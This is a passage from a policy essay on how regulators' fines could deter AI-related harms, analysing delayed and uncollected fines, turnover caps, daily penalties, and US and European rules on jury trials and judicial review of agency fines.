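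If those multiples held for AI companies, even a modest fine would be a strong deterrent. But Armour and colleagues found the reputational loss only where the misconduct hurt customers or investors. When it hurt outsiders, the share price did not fall by more than the fine would explain. Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found much the same for pollution. A company loses reputation when the people who deal with it learn that they cannot trust it, and pollution usually does not harm the polluter's customers.

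Many AI harms fall on outsiders too. The pensioner who sends money to a cloned voice has probably never heard of Tarn, and its paying users may be happy with the product, so most of the deterrence has to come from fines. A chatbot company that leaks its subscribers' conversations, by contrast, is more likely to lose business over it.

Share prices also react when investors learn of the misconduct, which may be long before the company pays. An agency that publishes a finding after two years damages a company's reputation even if an appeal delays payment. But this may not give agencies an advantage over courts, because a regulator that sues usually names the company when it files the claim, perhaps sooner than an agency would publish a decision.

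### Fines that arrive late

Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, had collected about 0.5% of the value of its fines by April 2026. That figure is accurate but rather misleading, because the regulator had collected 21 of the 35 fines listed on its *Fines* page, or 60%. The 35 fines were worth €4.04 billion, but most of those collected were small fines on councils, universities and other Irish organisations. Twelve of the 35 exceeded €1 million. The regulator had collected one of these, €17 million from Meta, and the other 11 were under appeal.

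Companies have good reason to behave this way. Suppose a company that contests a fine has an 80% chance of losing, keeps its money for three years while the case runs, and can earn 10% a year on it. On average, contesting then costs the equivalent of paying about 60% of the fine today, plus legal fees. If those fees are €1 million, an appeal is worthwhile for any fine above roughly €2.5 million. The Irish pattern is close to what this calculation predicts, except for Meta's decision to pay €17 million.

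The amount collected has hardly changed since April, although the fines have kept growing. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) put the fines at about €4.5 billion in September, with barely €20 million paid. The newest at that point was Google's €403 million fine over its use of people's location data, which the company had challenged in court by November, according to The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026). Even when the regulator wins in court, the money does not come in at once. In June the Irish High Court upheld a €530 million fine on TikTok but told the regulator to reconsider its order suspending data transfers to China, according to Stanciuc's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* (2026).

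An unpaid fine still costs the company something. The Irish Times' *Meta’s Irish arm sets aside €4bn to deal with data breach fines* (2026) reports a provision larger than the combined total of Meta's pending fines in the regulator's table, about €2.8 billion. Accountants normally require a provision when a company will probably have to pay, so Meta seems to take the fines seriously. But it keeps the cash during its appeals, and at a return of 5% a year, €2.8 billion earns about €140 million annually.

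Delay therefore weakens the deterrent effect of these fines but does not eliminate it. A company might face a €400 million fine that has an 80% chance of being upheld and falls due six years after the decision. At a 10% annual return, the expected cost is €181 million in today's money, about 45% of the headline figure. Looking only at the share collected so far would greatly understate the fine's effect.

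### Fines that never arrive

For Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, the problem has been *c*, the share of a fine that governments manage to collect. Clearview copies photographs from the internet, more than 60 billion by its own count, and lets police forces search them for a face. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined it nearly €100 million in total, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). The privacy campaign group noyb reports that Clearview ignored those decisions without challenging them.

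In October 2022 France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, fined Clearview €20 million, then the legal maximum, and gave it two months to stop processing French people's data unlawfully and delete what it held. Every day of delay after that would cost €100,000, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *France’s DPA fines Clearview AI €5.2 million for not complying*. Clearview sent no proof that it had complied, and in April 2023 the CNIL charged it €5.2 million, the equivalent of 52 days (EDPB, *Facial recognition*). A CNIL spokesperson confirmed then that the company had paid none of its penalties, TechCrunch's *France privacy watchdog fines Clearview again for failing to comply* reported. When a regulator collects nothing, *c* is zero and so is the fine the company expects to pay, even with a daily penalty added.

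Clearview did contest its British fine of £7.5 million, which the Information Commissioner imposed in May 2022. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that the Commissioner had lacked the power to impose it. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025 and sent the case back to the lower tribunal, which must decide it on the basis that British privacy law applies to the company (ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025)). Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal heard the case in October 2026.

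Clearview's case at the Court of Appeal is about jurisdiction (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The judges have to consider whether Clearview monitors the behaviour of people in Britain, or whether its work relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether serving foreign governments takes that work outside British law. If the company loses, the lower tribunal still has to hear its appeal on the merits, more than four years after the fine. A company that was sure it could never be forced to pay would have little reason to spend money on the litigation, so Clearview may have seen more risk in Britain, or wanted a precedent for use elsewhere.

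Replacing the agency with a court would probably not have helped, because American states generally refuse to enforce foreign fines, whether a regulator or a judge set them. Enforcement depends more on whether the company has money, staff or customers within reach. In 2021 Sweden's privacy regulator fined the Swedish police for using Clearview, and the police could hardly ignore the fine. Noyb instead filed a criminal complaint in Austria in October 2025 against Clearview and its managers, who could face prison, particularly if they travelled to Europe.

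The biggest AI developers sell subscriptions and employ people in Europe, so fining them would be more like fining Meta than Clearview. A small developer outside Europe that releases a model for anyone to download, and earns nothing in Europe, could be as hard to fine as Clearview, in which case increasing the fine, *F*, would not help.

### Ceilings that grow with turnover

A fixed maximum fine that would ruin Tarn might be an hour's revenue for Google, so many laws cap fines at a share of worldwide turnover. The AI Act's cap for general-purpose models is 3%. In the earlier example, an agency needs a fine of about €25 million to make a €5 million saving unprofitable. A 3% cap allows that fine only if the company's turnover exceeds about €840 million. Smaller companies could still profit from the breach after paying the maximum.

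Turnover is also a poor guide to how much harm a company can do. A young AI company may have little revenue but a widely used model, while a supermarket chain with enormous revenue may use AI only to order stock. For companies with few assets, Polinsky and Shavell suggest a partial answer, punishing the dangerous act without waiting for the harm. Suppose missing checks create a 10% chance of a €100 million fraud. A fine that applies only after a fraud has to be about €100 million, which Tarn could not pay. A fine for launching without the checks needs to be only €10 million to have the same expected value, assuming regulators always detect the breach. Regulators can also impose it before anyone loses money.

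### Daily penalties

A daily penalty for ignoring an order has a big advantage over an ordinary fine because the regulator is already watching the company, which raises the chance of detection from 0.3 in the earlier example to nearly 1. If Tarn earns €500,000 a month by keeping an unlawful feature, it gains about €17,000 a day. With an 80% chance that the penalty survives review, a rate above roughly €21,000 a day makes it cheaper for Tarn to obey than to keep the feature, if the regulator can collect the money. A one-off fine would have to be far larger to have the same effect.

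Daily penalties punish a wrongly accused company for every day it refuses to change a lawful product, so courts need to be able to suspend them quickly.

### Discounts for paying early

Spain encourages companies to pay instead of appealing. Under its general law on administrative procedure, a company can get at least 20% off a fine for admitting responsibility and at least 20% for paying before the final decision, and it can combine the two discounts. In return, it gives up any appeal within the administration. Spain's privacy regulator regularly closes cases this way.

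The discount a company will accept depends on when it would otherwise have to pay. Suppose again that it has an 80% chance of losing an appeal that takes three years, and that it earns 10% a year. If it can keep its money during the appeal, contesting costs it about 60% of the fine in today's money, so it needs a discount of roughly 40% to settle. If it has to pay at the start and gets the money back with interest if it wins, contesting costs it 80% of the fine, and a 20% discount is enough. Legal costs would reduce both discounts. A government that ends the benefit of delay can therefore offer much smaller discounts.

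A discount can only lower what a company planning a breach expects to pay, because the company knows it can later choose whichever is cheaper, the discounted fine or an appeal. The benefit is that settlements free officials and lawyers for other cases. If a 50% discount cuts a €15 million fine to €7.5 million, and an appeal would have cost the company €9 million, the agency has to punish 36% of breaches instead of 30% to deter as much as before. Spain's approach makes sense for a regulator with a long queue of complaints, but less sense for one that handles three large cases a year.

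### Bank guarantees during appeals

In European competition cases, a company that appeals can pay the fine provisionally or provide a bank guarantee, which is a bank's promise to pay if the company loses. Google used a guarantee to cover its shopping fine for seven years. A guarantee protects *c* because the government gets its money even if the company goes bankrupt or moves its assets abroad.

Charging interest offsets the effect of *t*. Without interest, a company that earns 10% a year saves about 25% of the fine by delaying payment for three years. If the fine grows by 5% a year, the saving falls to about 13%, and the bank's fee for the guarantee reduces it further. Interest at the company's own rate of return would remove the saving. By charging interest, Ireland could discourage some appeals without making companies pay before a judge has reviewed the case.

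Guarantees are harder on small companies. A bank may demand cash as security from a start-up, and the guarantee then ties up as much money as paying the fine would. The start-up may have closed by the time a court decides whether the fine was lawful. A court should therefore be able to waive the requirement for a company that could not survive it.

### Fear of wrongful fines

Stronger penalties also discourage more lawful products, because regulators can wrongly fine innocent companies. Suppose regulators investigate 30% of companies in Tarn's market and wrongly fine 5% of the innocent ones they investigate. With a €15 million fine, an innocent company expects to lose €225,000. If it would earn only €150,000 from a lawful voice service for people who have lost their speech, it will not launch the service.

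Turnover-based ceilings can make this worse for large companies. At the same error rates, a company that risks a €300 million fine expects to lose €4.5 million on a lawful product, however small the product is. Companies may also become too cautious instead of withdrawing a product, a point Polinsky and Shavell credit to Richard Craswell and John Calfee. A medical chatbot that refuses to discuss medicines avoids some fines, but it can't help a patient who wants to know whether two pills are dangerous together.

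There is some evidence of this. In 2024 Meta withheld a new image-processing model from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. It is hard to know how much of that decision came from fear of fines and how much was bargaining with regulators, since a company that dislikes a rule has reason to exaggerate its effects.

The objection is a good argument against large fines for breaching vague duties, but a much weaker one against agency fines. An innocent company's expected loss also depends on *q*, the chance that a fine is upheld on appeal, and appeals help if they overturn wrongful fines more often than correct ones. If only 40% of wrongful fines are upheld, the expected loss in the first example falls from €225,000 to €90,000, and the voice service becomes worth launching. A court that decides the case from the start could provide the same protection, so the quality of the review matters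 more than which body sets the fine first. Appeals that defer heavily to the agency would protect innocent companies much less.

Clearer rules would help innocent companies without lowering the fine that guilty companies expect to pay. If Tarn can ask the regulator before launch whether its identity check is good enough, and rely on the answer, its chance of a wrongful fine falls sharply. A competitor that launches with no checks gains nothing from that advice. Lowering the maximum fine would reduce the penalty for both companies.

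## When a US agency may fine without a jury

Most legislatures can choose how closely judges check an agency's fines. The US Congress has less freedom because the Constitution gives companies a right to a jury in many civil cases. The Supreme Court has ruled twice since 2024 on whether agency fines violate that right, first against the securities regulator and then in favour of the telecoms regulator. Any federal AI regulator's fines would have to comply with both decisions.

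### The argument in SEC v. Jarkesy

In *SEC v. Jarkesy*, six of the nine justices of the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not fine the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy for securities fraud without giving him the chance of a jury trial. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law" worth more than $20. These include claims under modern statutes if the claims are "legal in nature".
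2. A civil penalty is a legal remedy.
3. Securities fraud closely resembles fraud at common law, the body of rules that English and American judges built up case by case.
4. The claim falls outside an exception for "public rights", which agencies may decide without a jury.

Therefore the SEC had to sue Jarkesy in a federal court, where he could ask for a jury.

"Legal" here refers to the kind of claim once heard in English courts of law, which sat with juries and could make a wrongdoer pay money as a punishment. Separate courts of equity, which had no juries, could order someone to do or stop doing something, or to hand back wrongful gains. The American jury right still follows this division, so a regulator seeking an injunction does not have to persuade a jury. The Jarkesy ruling therefore slows punishment much more than it slows court orders to stop a harm.

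The justices treated the remedy as almost decisive. A payment that only restores the victim's position is equitable, and one that punishes or deters is legal. When setting a penalty, the SEC has to weigh factors such as recklessness, earlier offences and the need for deterrence, and it may keep the money instead of passing it to investors. Fines under an AI law would almost certainly count as legal on this test, because a fine of, for example, 3% of turnover has little to do with what any victim lost.

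Most of the dispute was therefore about the public rights exception, which covers matters that Congress or the executive could historically settle without a court, such as taxes, customs, immigration, public lands and pensions. The SEC argued that Congress had created a new duty owed to the government, so it could let an agency enforce that duty. The majority replied that misleading investors is still fraud, whichever statute forbids it and whoever brings the case. It also held that the efficiency of agency hearings was not a reason to widen the exception. Speed is the main argument for agency fines, but under this ruling it cannot justify taking a fraud case away from a jury.

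### Duties unknown to the common law

In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Supreme Court unanimously let a workplace safety agency fine two employers without a jury after employees had died. The majority in *Jarkesy* said this decision did not help the SEC because the safety rules "resembled a detailed building code". For example, an employer could dig a trench wall at 90 degrees in solid rock, but had to slope it at 63 degrees in compacted angular gravel and at 26 degrees in loose, rounded sand. The majority reasoned that Congress could give such cases to an agency because common-law judges had never heard claims about the angle of a trench, but that it could not do the same with a claim borrowed from the common law.

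Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, rejected this distinction in dissent. She argued that injured workers had sued for negligence long before Congress passed the safety law, and that securities law also has many technical rules. Her objection has some force, because the majority never explained how closely a modern duty must resemble an old one before a company gets a jury, and nearly any rule against causing harm resembles negligence if described broadly enough.

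She also warned that Congress had passed more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose civil penalties. That count dates from 1986, and she quoted a finding that the trend had, if anything, accelerated, so the current total is probably higher. But far fewer statutes are likely to be at risk, because many enforce technical duties like the one in *Atlas Roofing* or concern matters such as tax and customs.

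The ruling limits some agencies far more than others. The SEC can take its fraud cases to court instead. The Department of Agriculture and the mine safety commission can seek civil penalties only in-house, according to Sotomayor, so a successful challenge could leave them unable to fine anyone until Congress acts. Some agencies changed course without being forced to. Arnold & Porter's *Post-Jarkesy Litigation Over the Scope of the Jury Trial Right* (2025) reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates energy markets, ended its in-house proceedings in September 2024. If Congress writes an AI law, it could easily avoid this problem by giving the regulator the power to sue as well as to fine.

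### A fine that binds nobody

The fines that the telecoms regulator, the FCC, issued over phone location data raised a different issue, because its penalties are non-binding. AT&T and Verizon had sold their customers' locations, through intermediaries, to companies offering services such as roadside assistance. In 2018 journalists revealed security failures. One service was supposed to give police a phone's location only if they uploaded a warrant or similar document, but a Missouri sheriff reportedly got the data by uploading irrelevant papers. In 2024 the FCC ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million.

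AT&T and Verizon could have refused to pay their FCC fines and asked for a jury if the Justice Department sued. Instead they paid, appealed to judges who sat without a jury, and argued that the FCC had denied them a jury trial. One federal appeals court agreed with AT&T, and another rejected Verizon's argument. On 4 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled for the FCC by eight votes to one.

Chief Justice Roberts, who also wrote the majority opinion in Jarkesy's case, reasoned that the Seventh Amendment requires a jury before a company's liability becomes final, but not at any particular earlier stage. He relied partly on a 1915 case in which a regulator ordered a railway to compensate an overcharged customer. The customer could collect only by winning before a jury, though the regulator's report counted as evidence. The findings in an FCC order don't have even that effect at the later trial.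 The SEC, by contrast, could take Jarkesy's penalty out of his wages without a jury ever deciding whether he had committed fraud.

Roberts also gave weight to the FCC's lack of power over a company that refuses to pay, which it cannot even charge interest. If Congress copied this scheme for AI, it would have to be careful about improving it. Adding interest from the date of the order, for example, would make the order itself cost the company money before any trial, and a court might then treat the fine as binding.

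#### The argument about coercion

The phone companies also argued that the FCC had pressured them into giving up their right to a jury. They were certain to get a hearing if they paid, but only before judges who deferred to the FCC. If they refused, they might spend years under an official finding of wrongdoing, waiting for a trial that never came. The government may not make a constitutional right so burdensome to use that people give it up.

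Roberts thought this argument a poor fit because the jury right applies only once the government sues. A company the Justice Department never sues has lost nothing, just as a defendant has no complaint when a prosecutor drops the charges. He did not think damage to a company's reputation changed this, since an ordinary lawsuit or indictment also brings bad publicity before a jury hears the evidence.

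This is right about the money, but the FCC keeps some power over companies that refuse to pay. It may raise the underlying facts again in a later proceeding, although the company can contest them afresh. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026) adds that the agency can still investigate a company at length and publish detailed findings against it, which often leads companies to settle.

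#### Thomas's dissent

Justice Thomas agreed with the other justices about how the law should work from now on, but he dissented because he thought AT&T and Verizon could not have known it worked that way when they paid. The FCC had ordered each company to pay within 30 days and had insisted in the same orders that it needed no jury. Courts in several states had refused to let companies challenge the FCC's reading of the law in a collection case, and no phone company had ever had a jury trial in one. The government accepted only during the litigation that the orders were not binding. Thomas would have let the companies start again with a correct understanding of their options.

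He seems to be right about this, and the majority did not really reject the point, since it left open whether the companies could get their money back. AP's *Supreme Court sides with Trump administration on federal regulation of telecom companies* (2026) describes the government's change of position as a concession that could shift the regulatory landscape. A company that receives such an order today knows it can ignore the order.

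Notice & Comment's *After FCC v. AT&T* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that the decision leaves Jarkesy with little force because it lets agencies rule first on a case again. How true this is depends on how many companies pay without a trial. If most do, the FCC's fines will work much like binding ones, and few will reach a jury.

### Paying or refusing

Few companies refused to pay before 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, but the calculation has changed. Suppose a company like AT&T is ordered to pay $57 million. If it pays and appeals, it has an 80% chance of losing and spends $1 million on lawyers, so its expected loss is about $47 million. If it refuses, there is a 50% chance that the Justice Department sues. A trial would cost the company $5 million, and the government's chance of winning would be only 70%, because it would have to prove its case again. The company's expected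 loss from refusing is therefore about $22 million. Even if the department were certain to sue, the expected loss would be about $45 million, still slightly less than from paying, and the company would keep its money for years in the meantime.

If a company is ordered to pay a small fine, say $100,000, and a trial would cost $500,000, refusing is cheaper than paying only if the chance of a lawsuit is below about 18%. The chance may well be that low, because the Justice Department has little reason to spend its lawyers' time on $100,000. Non-binding fines could therefore become less effective against both large companies, which refuse because a trial is worth the expense, and small ones, which refuse because they are unlikely to be sued.

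Dependence on the Justice Department also adds delay. The department has five years to sue, so it could have waited until 2029 to bring a case against AT&T over failures that journalists exposed in 2018. The chance that the department sues also becomes part of *c*, the share of the fine that the government collects, in the formula for the expected penalty. If the department sues over only half of the unpaid orders, a fine against a company that refuses to pay deters at most half as much as a binding fine of the same size.

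The Congressional Research Service notes that some commentators expect only a small increase in the department's workload. It also suggests avoiding the problem by letting the agency bring its own cases. The SEC already litigates in federal court with its own lawyers. An AI regulator with that power would choose which of its fines to pursue, but it would still have to win a trial to collect from a company that refused to pay.

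Any change in behaviour will reach well beyond telecoms, since at least eleven other federal statutes have similar procedures, according to one brief to the Court. Under one of them, the energy regulator can assess a penalty over a hydropower project. If the company does not pay within 60 days, the regulator can sue to collect, and a court decides the facts and the law afresh.

### Letting the company choose a court

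Some members of Congress have proposed letting a company move an in-house case to federal court. Members made similar proposals during the earlier dispute over the SEC's win rates. The agency would file its accusation as it does now, and the company could then accept the agency's hearing or ask for a federal judge and, where the right applies, a jury. A company that chose the agency's hearing would be giving up any jury right voluntarily.

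The law professor Jason Mazzone points out that common-law claims often never reach a jury because people so frequently waive their right to one (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Mazzone on Waiver of the Seventh Amendment After SEC v. Jarkesy*, 2026). The phone companies' case also gives the proposal some support. If the government may offer a choice between a juryless appeal and a possible jury trial, it can probably offer a simple choice between an agency and a court.

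The proposal could save considerable time. If an in-house case takes 12 months, a court case takes 36, and 30% of companies choose court, the average is about 19 months. Companies with simple cases would have a cheap way to resolve them, and a company that distrusted the agency could not complain that it had been forced into the in-house process.

The companies that gain most from delay are likely to be among those that choose court. If Tarn, the voice-cloning company, were American and earned $500,000 a month from an unlawful feature, moving its case to court would let it keep the feature running for another 24 months and earn another $12 million. The regulator would need to ask the judge for a preliminary injunction when the case reached court, or raise the eventual fine by at least as much as Tarn had earned in the meantime. Congress would also have to set a short deadline for choosing.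 Otherwise a company could sit through most of the agency's hearing and move to court only if it expected to lose.

### How the appeals courts draw the line

Since Jarkesy's case, federal appeals courts have had to decide which other cases belong before a jury. Each court covers a region, called a circuit, and does not have to agree with the others. The Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026) reviews the main rulings.

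| Case | Conduct the agency acted against | May the agency decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Axalta (Third Circuit) | Breaking rules on sending hazardous goods by air | Yes |
| Sligo Creek (Fourth Circuit) | Breaking health and safety rules for nursing homes in Medicare, the public insurance scheme | Yes |
| Ortega (Fifth Circuit) | Unsound banking and breach of duty by two bank officers | Yes |
| Bonan (Seventh Circuit) | Similar conduct by a bank's board member | Yes |
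| Texas Tobacco Barn (Fifth Circuit) | Selling flavoured vapes without authorisation | No |
| Sun Valley (Third Circuit) | Failing to give migrant farm workers the housing and kitchen access in their job terms | No |
| Intuit (Fifth Circuit) | Misleading advertisements for "free" products | No, although the agency did not fine the company |

The Third and Fourth Circuits mostly compare the duty with old common-law claims. The air cargo rules were detailed technical instructions, so the judges treated them like the trench rules. The farm's failure to provide housing and kitchens looked more like a breach of contract, which common-law courts have always heard, so the same circuit sent that case to court.

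The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, asks instead whether the government has a long history of deciding this kind of case without courts. Banking passed that test, but public health did not in the vape seller's case, because the government could not show that Congress and the executive had historically settled such cases alone. The judges compared selling unauthorised vapes with old lawsuits over bad food and wine, and did not accept that a new and comprehensive scheme for regulating tobacco was enough to create a public right.

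The Seventh Circuit's August 2026 decision on the bank is among the newest. Law360's *In 'Close' Call, 7th Circ. Backs FDIC In-House Enforcement* quotes the judges calling it a "close and challenging call". They found the question hard even in banking, which the federal government has regulated for well over a century, so other agencies may find in-house enforcement harder to defend.

The Intuit ruling of March 2026 is the most worrying for a regulator that wants to stop a harm quickly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had issued a 20-year order barring Intuit, a tax software company, from advertising products as free. The FTC had not fined Intuit, so the jury right did not apply. The Fifth Circuit still annulled the order, because deceptive advertising resembles fraud and the Constitution reserves such disputes for federal courts. If other circuits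 followed the ruling, an agency would have to ask a judge even to stop a company from making false claims. The government did not appeal, so for now the ruling binds only the Fifth Circuit, but national companies can often choose which appeals court hears a challenge to an FTC order.

The Supreme Court may soon clarify some of this. It heard the farm's case on 10 November 2026, and Totenberg and Hopz (2026) reported in *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine* that the justices looked divided. A narrow ruling about migrant workers' visas would have little bearing on AI, because immigration already falls under the public rights exception. A broader ruling on which duties count as contracts, or on whether *Atlas Roofing* is still good law, could affect almost every federal fine.

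### Three fines an AI regulator might impose

#### A false claim about a model

Suppose Tarn advertises that its filter blocks 99% of attempts to clone a voice without permission, when its own tests show 60%. A court would almost certainly overturn a binding fine that a federal agency imposed for this without a jury, because the fine is a legal remedy and a false statement about a product that people rely on is very close to common-law fraud.

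The agency is unlikely to win by arguing that consumer law is broader than fraud, even though it may not have to prove that Tarn intended to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. Securities law also differs from common-law fraud, and the SEC does not have to prove that investors suffered harm, but the majority in Jarkesy's case still found the two close enough. To act against Tarn, an agency would have to sue, offer a settlement, or issue a non-binding fine and hope that Tarn paid.

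#### A missing safety framework

Suppose a federal law requires developers of the most powerful models to file a safety framework, a written plan for finding and managing severe risks, before they release a model, and a developer releases one without filing. Common-law courts never heard claims about unfiled safety plans, and the developer violates the requirement whether or not the model hurts anybody. The Fourth Circuit relied on a similar point about nursing homes, which the government can fine even when no resident has been harmed. *Atlas Roofing* probably still covers a fine for this violation, so the agency could impose it without a jury in most of the country.

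An agency fine without a jury would be harder to defend in the Fifth Circuit. Congress and the executive have no history of deciding AI matters alone, and a developer could compare failing to file a framework with selling defective goods, as the judges did with selling vapes. The comparison is weaker than in that case, though, because the breach is a failure to send the government a document, not a sale to a customer.

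Small changes to the duty could change the answer. If a developer files a framework that falsely claims it has tested for dangerous capabilities, the case resembles fraud. If the law requires developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent disasters, the duty resembles negligence, and a company would have a good argument for a jury. A rule that specifies exactly which tests to run and when to report them would be much closer to the trench table. Congress therefore has a constitutional reason to write precise technical rules if it wants binding agency fines, but such rules go out of date fastest as AI models change.

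Even a precise rule would rest on *Atlas Roofing*, whose future is uncertain. The majority in Jarkesy's case declined to say whether it was still good law, and Justice Gorsuch, in a separate opinion that Justice Thomas joined, called it a departure from American legal tradition. Showalter argues in *Jarkesy and Gravitational Pull* that text and history clearly favoured the majority while precedent was mixed, which suggests that agency fines without a jury survive mainly because of precedent.

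Fines for exporting AI chips without a licence would be safer from a jury-trial challenge. The Supreme Court has long treated foreign commerce as a matter Congress can leave to officials, and the majority in Jarkesy repeated this when discussing a 1909 ruling that let customs officials fine a steamship company.

#### A fine by a state agency

The Seventh Amendment binds only the federal government. If a state regulator fined Tarn for the same false claim about its filter, Tarn could not rely directly on Jarkesy's case. It would have to rely on the state's constitution, and many state constitutions also guarantee juries in civil cases.

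State courts are only beginning to work out what the Jarkesy ruling means for them. In July 2026 Delaware's highest court declined to apply it to a state securities fraud case, finding no similar common-law cases that required a jury, according to Law360's *Del. High Court Says Jarkesy Doesn't Extend To State Cases*. The US Supreme Court had found that securities fraud closely resembles common-law fraud, so the two courts reached opposite conclusions about much the same conduct. Pennsylvania's highest court has agreed to hear a similar challenge, and at least two other state supreme courts had already taken such cases, according to Law360's *Pa. Justices To Hear Jarkesy-Like Appeal Of Securities Fine*.

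A federal agency might need a jury to punish a company for a false safety claim about a chatbot sold nationwide, while a state agency with far fewer engineers could impose a binding fine for the same claim. A state that wants its agency to have this power should still check its own constitution before writing the law, and should also let the agency sue in case the state's courts rule that such fines require a jury.

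### Commissioners the president can dismiss

Agency fines depend on trust in the officials who set them, and in 2026 the Supreme Court changed who those officials answer to. Congress had designed the FTC to be independent. No more than three of its five commissioners could come from one party, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter without any of these grounds. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three and overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected commissioners. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes Chief Justice Roberts's reasoning that the FTC "unquestionably exercises executive power" and so must answer to the president.

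The ruling lets the president remove the heads of most independent agencies at will, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). The Federal Reserve is an exception, since the Court protected a member of its board in a separate decision the same day. An AI commission would probably not get similar protection. The National Law Review reports that the FTC had only two commissioners left, both from the president's party.

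A president can now dismiss a commissioner for fining an ally or for refusing to fine a critic, which weakens the case for binding federal fines. Zheng found that the SEC's in-house penalties were lower for politically connected defendants at a time when its commissioners were more secure in their jobs. A jury would protect the critic, because the government could not collect the fine until it had proved its case to people the president cannot dismiss. But a jury would not help if the agency decided to ignore an ally's breach.

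Taking cases to court does not remove the president's influence either, because the president can also dismiss the attorney general, who runs the Justice Department. A non-binding fine is more exposed to that influence than a lawsuit by the agency itself, because two sets of officials the president can dismiss, at the agency and at the Justice Department, must act before a company that refuses to pay faces a jury. State regulators answer to their own governors, legislatures or voters, so they can still act when federal officials will not.

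When the Fifth Circuit annulled Jarkesy's fine in 2022, it also held that Congress had made the SEC's in-house judges too hard to remove and had given the agency too little guidance on when to use its own hearings instead of a court. The Supreme Court decided the case on the jury right alone and left both points open. If it eventually agrees with the Fifth Circuit about removal, agencies' in-house judges could become easier for their superiors to dismiss, and companies would have another reason to ask for a court.

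## When European courts uphold, cut or annul agency fines

In the United States, the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy had the right to a jury trial before the SEC could fine him. A European company usually sees a judge only after the agency has fined it. Premise 4 of the argument for agency fines, that courts can correct an agency's mistakes on appeal, therefore matters more in Europe. European law allows agencies to punish companies only because a court can review their decisions.

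### Why Europe lets the agency go first

The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain as well as the EU's member states, gives anyone facing a criminal charge the right to a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. A government could avoid this by renaming its crimes "administrative offences", so the European Court of Human Rights decides for itself whether a charge is criminal. It uses a test from *Engel and Others v. the Netherlands* (1976), a case about soldiers punished under Dutch army disciplinary rules. The judges consider how national law classifies the offence, what kind of offence it is, and how severe the penalty could be. The classification matters least. An offence is normally criminal if the rule applies to the general public and the penalty is meant to punish and deter, and a severe enough maximum penalty can make it criminal by itself.

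Fines under the EU's AI Act would very probably pass this test, because they can reach 3% of worldwide turnover and the Act requires them to be "dissuasive". But an agency that investigates, accuses and fines a company is hardly an independent tribunal.

Italy's competition authority fined the drug company Menarini €6 million in 2003 for fixing prices and sharing out the market in diabetes tests (White & Case, 2011). Menarini lost its appeals in Italy and complained to the European Court of Human Rights that no proper court had decided its case. In *Affaire A. Menarini Diagnostics S.r.l. c. Italie* (2011), the court agreed that the fine was criminal but found no breach of the European Convention on Human Rights. Mollmann (2014), in *Due Process in Antitrust Proceedings Before the European Commission*, summarises the rule that an agency may impose such a penalty if the company can appeal to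 a tribunal with full jurisdiction over the facts and the law.

The judges disagreed about what "full" means. The Italian courts could review the facts and change the fine, but said they could not replace the authority's technical assessments with their own. The majority was satisfied because the courts had examined the evidence closely. Judge Pinto de Albuquerque dissented, arguing in essence that a court that must accept an agency's expert judgement has not decided the whole case. His objection would matter a good deal in an AI case, where the dispute may be over whether the agency tested a model properly.

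Mollmann doubts that *Menarini* settles the question, because it did not come from the court's Grand Chamber, which decides its most important cases. But Berrisch (2014) notes that the EU's Court of Justice has adopted essentially the same reasoning for the European Commission's fines, in a case about the lift maker Schindler.

*Menarini* may be a bigger problem in Britain. If Ofcom fined Tarn, the voice-cloning company, the appeal judges would not decide the case again. Tarn could argue that a fine of up to 10% of its revenue is criminal and that these judges lack full jurisdiction. Ofcom could reply that British judges review a decision more closely when more is at stake. It is unclear who would win, but a right to a fuller appeal would remove the problem.

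### Judges who can set the fine themselves

EU judges normally review only whether a decision is lawful. If they find a serious error, they annul the decision and the institution responsible has to start again. But they have unlimited jurisdiction over the Commission's fines, including those under the AI Act, so they can also change the amount.

Suppose the Commission fines a provider €12 million for a breach that it thinks lasted three years, and the judges find that it lasted two. If the judges could only annul the decision, the Commission would have to adopt a new one, which the provider could challenge again. With unlimited jurisdiction, the judges can reduce the fine to €8 million in the judgment itself.

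The power covers decisions "fixing a fine". Courts would give an order to withdraw a model only the ordinary review of legality, although the order could cost the provider far more than the fine.

Judges also use the power cautiously. The General Court, which hears these appeals first, typically does not try to replace the Commission's assessment of the evidence, according to *The Appeals Process* (Hüschelrath and Smuda, 2014). The Court of Justice hears further appeals on points of law. But in December 2011, ten weeks after *Menarini*, it ruled in a case about the copper company KME that the General Court could not use the Commission's discretion as a reason to skip an in-depth review of the law and the facts.

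The courts very rarely increase a fine. In 2007 the General Court raised a fine of about €35 million on the chemicals company BASF, but by less than one per cent. A company that appeals therefore risks little beyond legal fees. If judges raised fines more readily, they would discourage hopeless appeals but might also deter companies with good cases.

### How often companies win

Hüschelrath and Smuda followed 467 corporate groups that the Commission found guilty of taking part in 88 cartels (secret agreements between competitors) between 2000 and 2012. Half of them, 234 groups, appealed, and 47% of those got their fines reduced. The average wait was 49 months.

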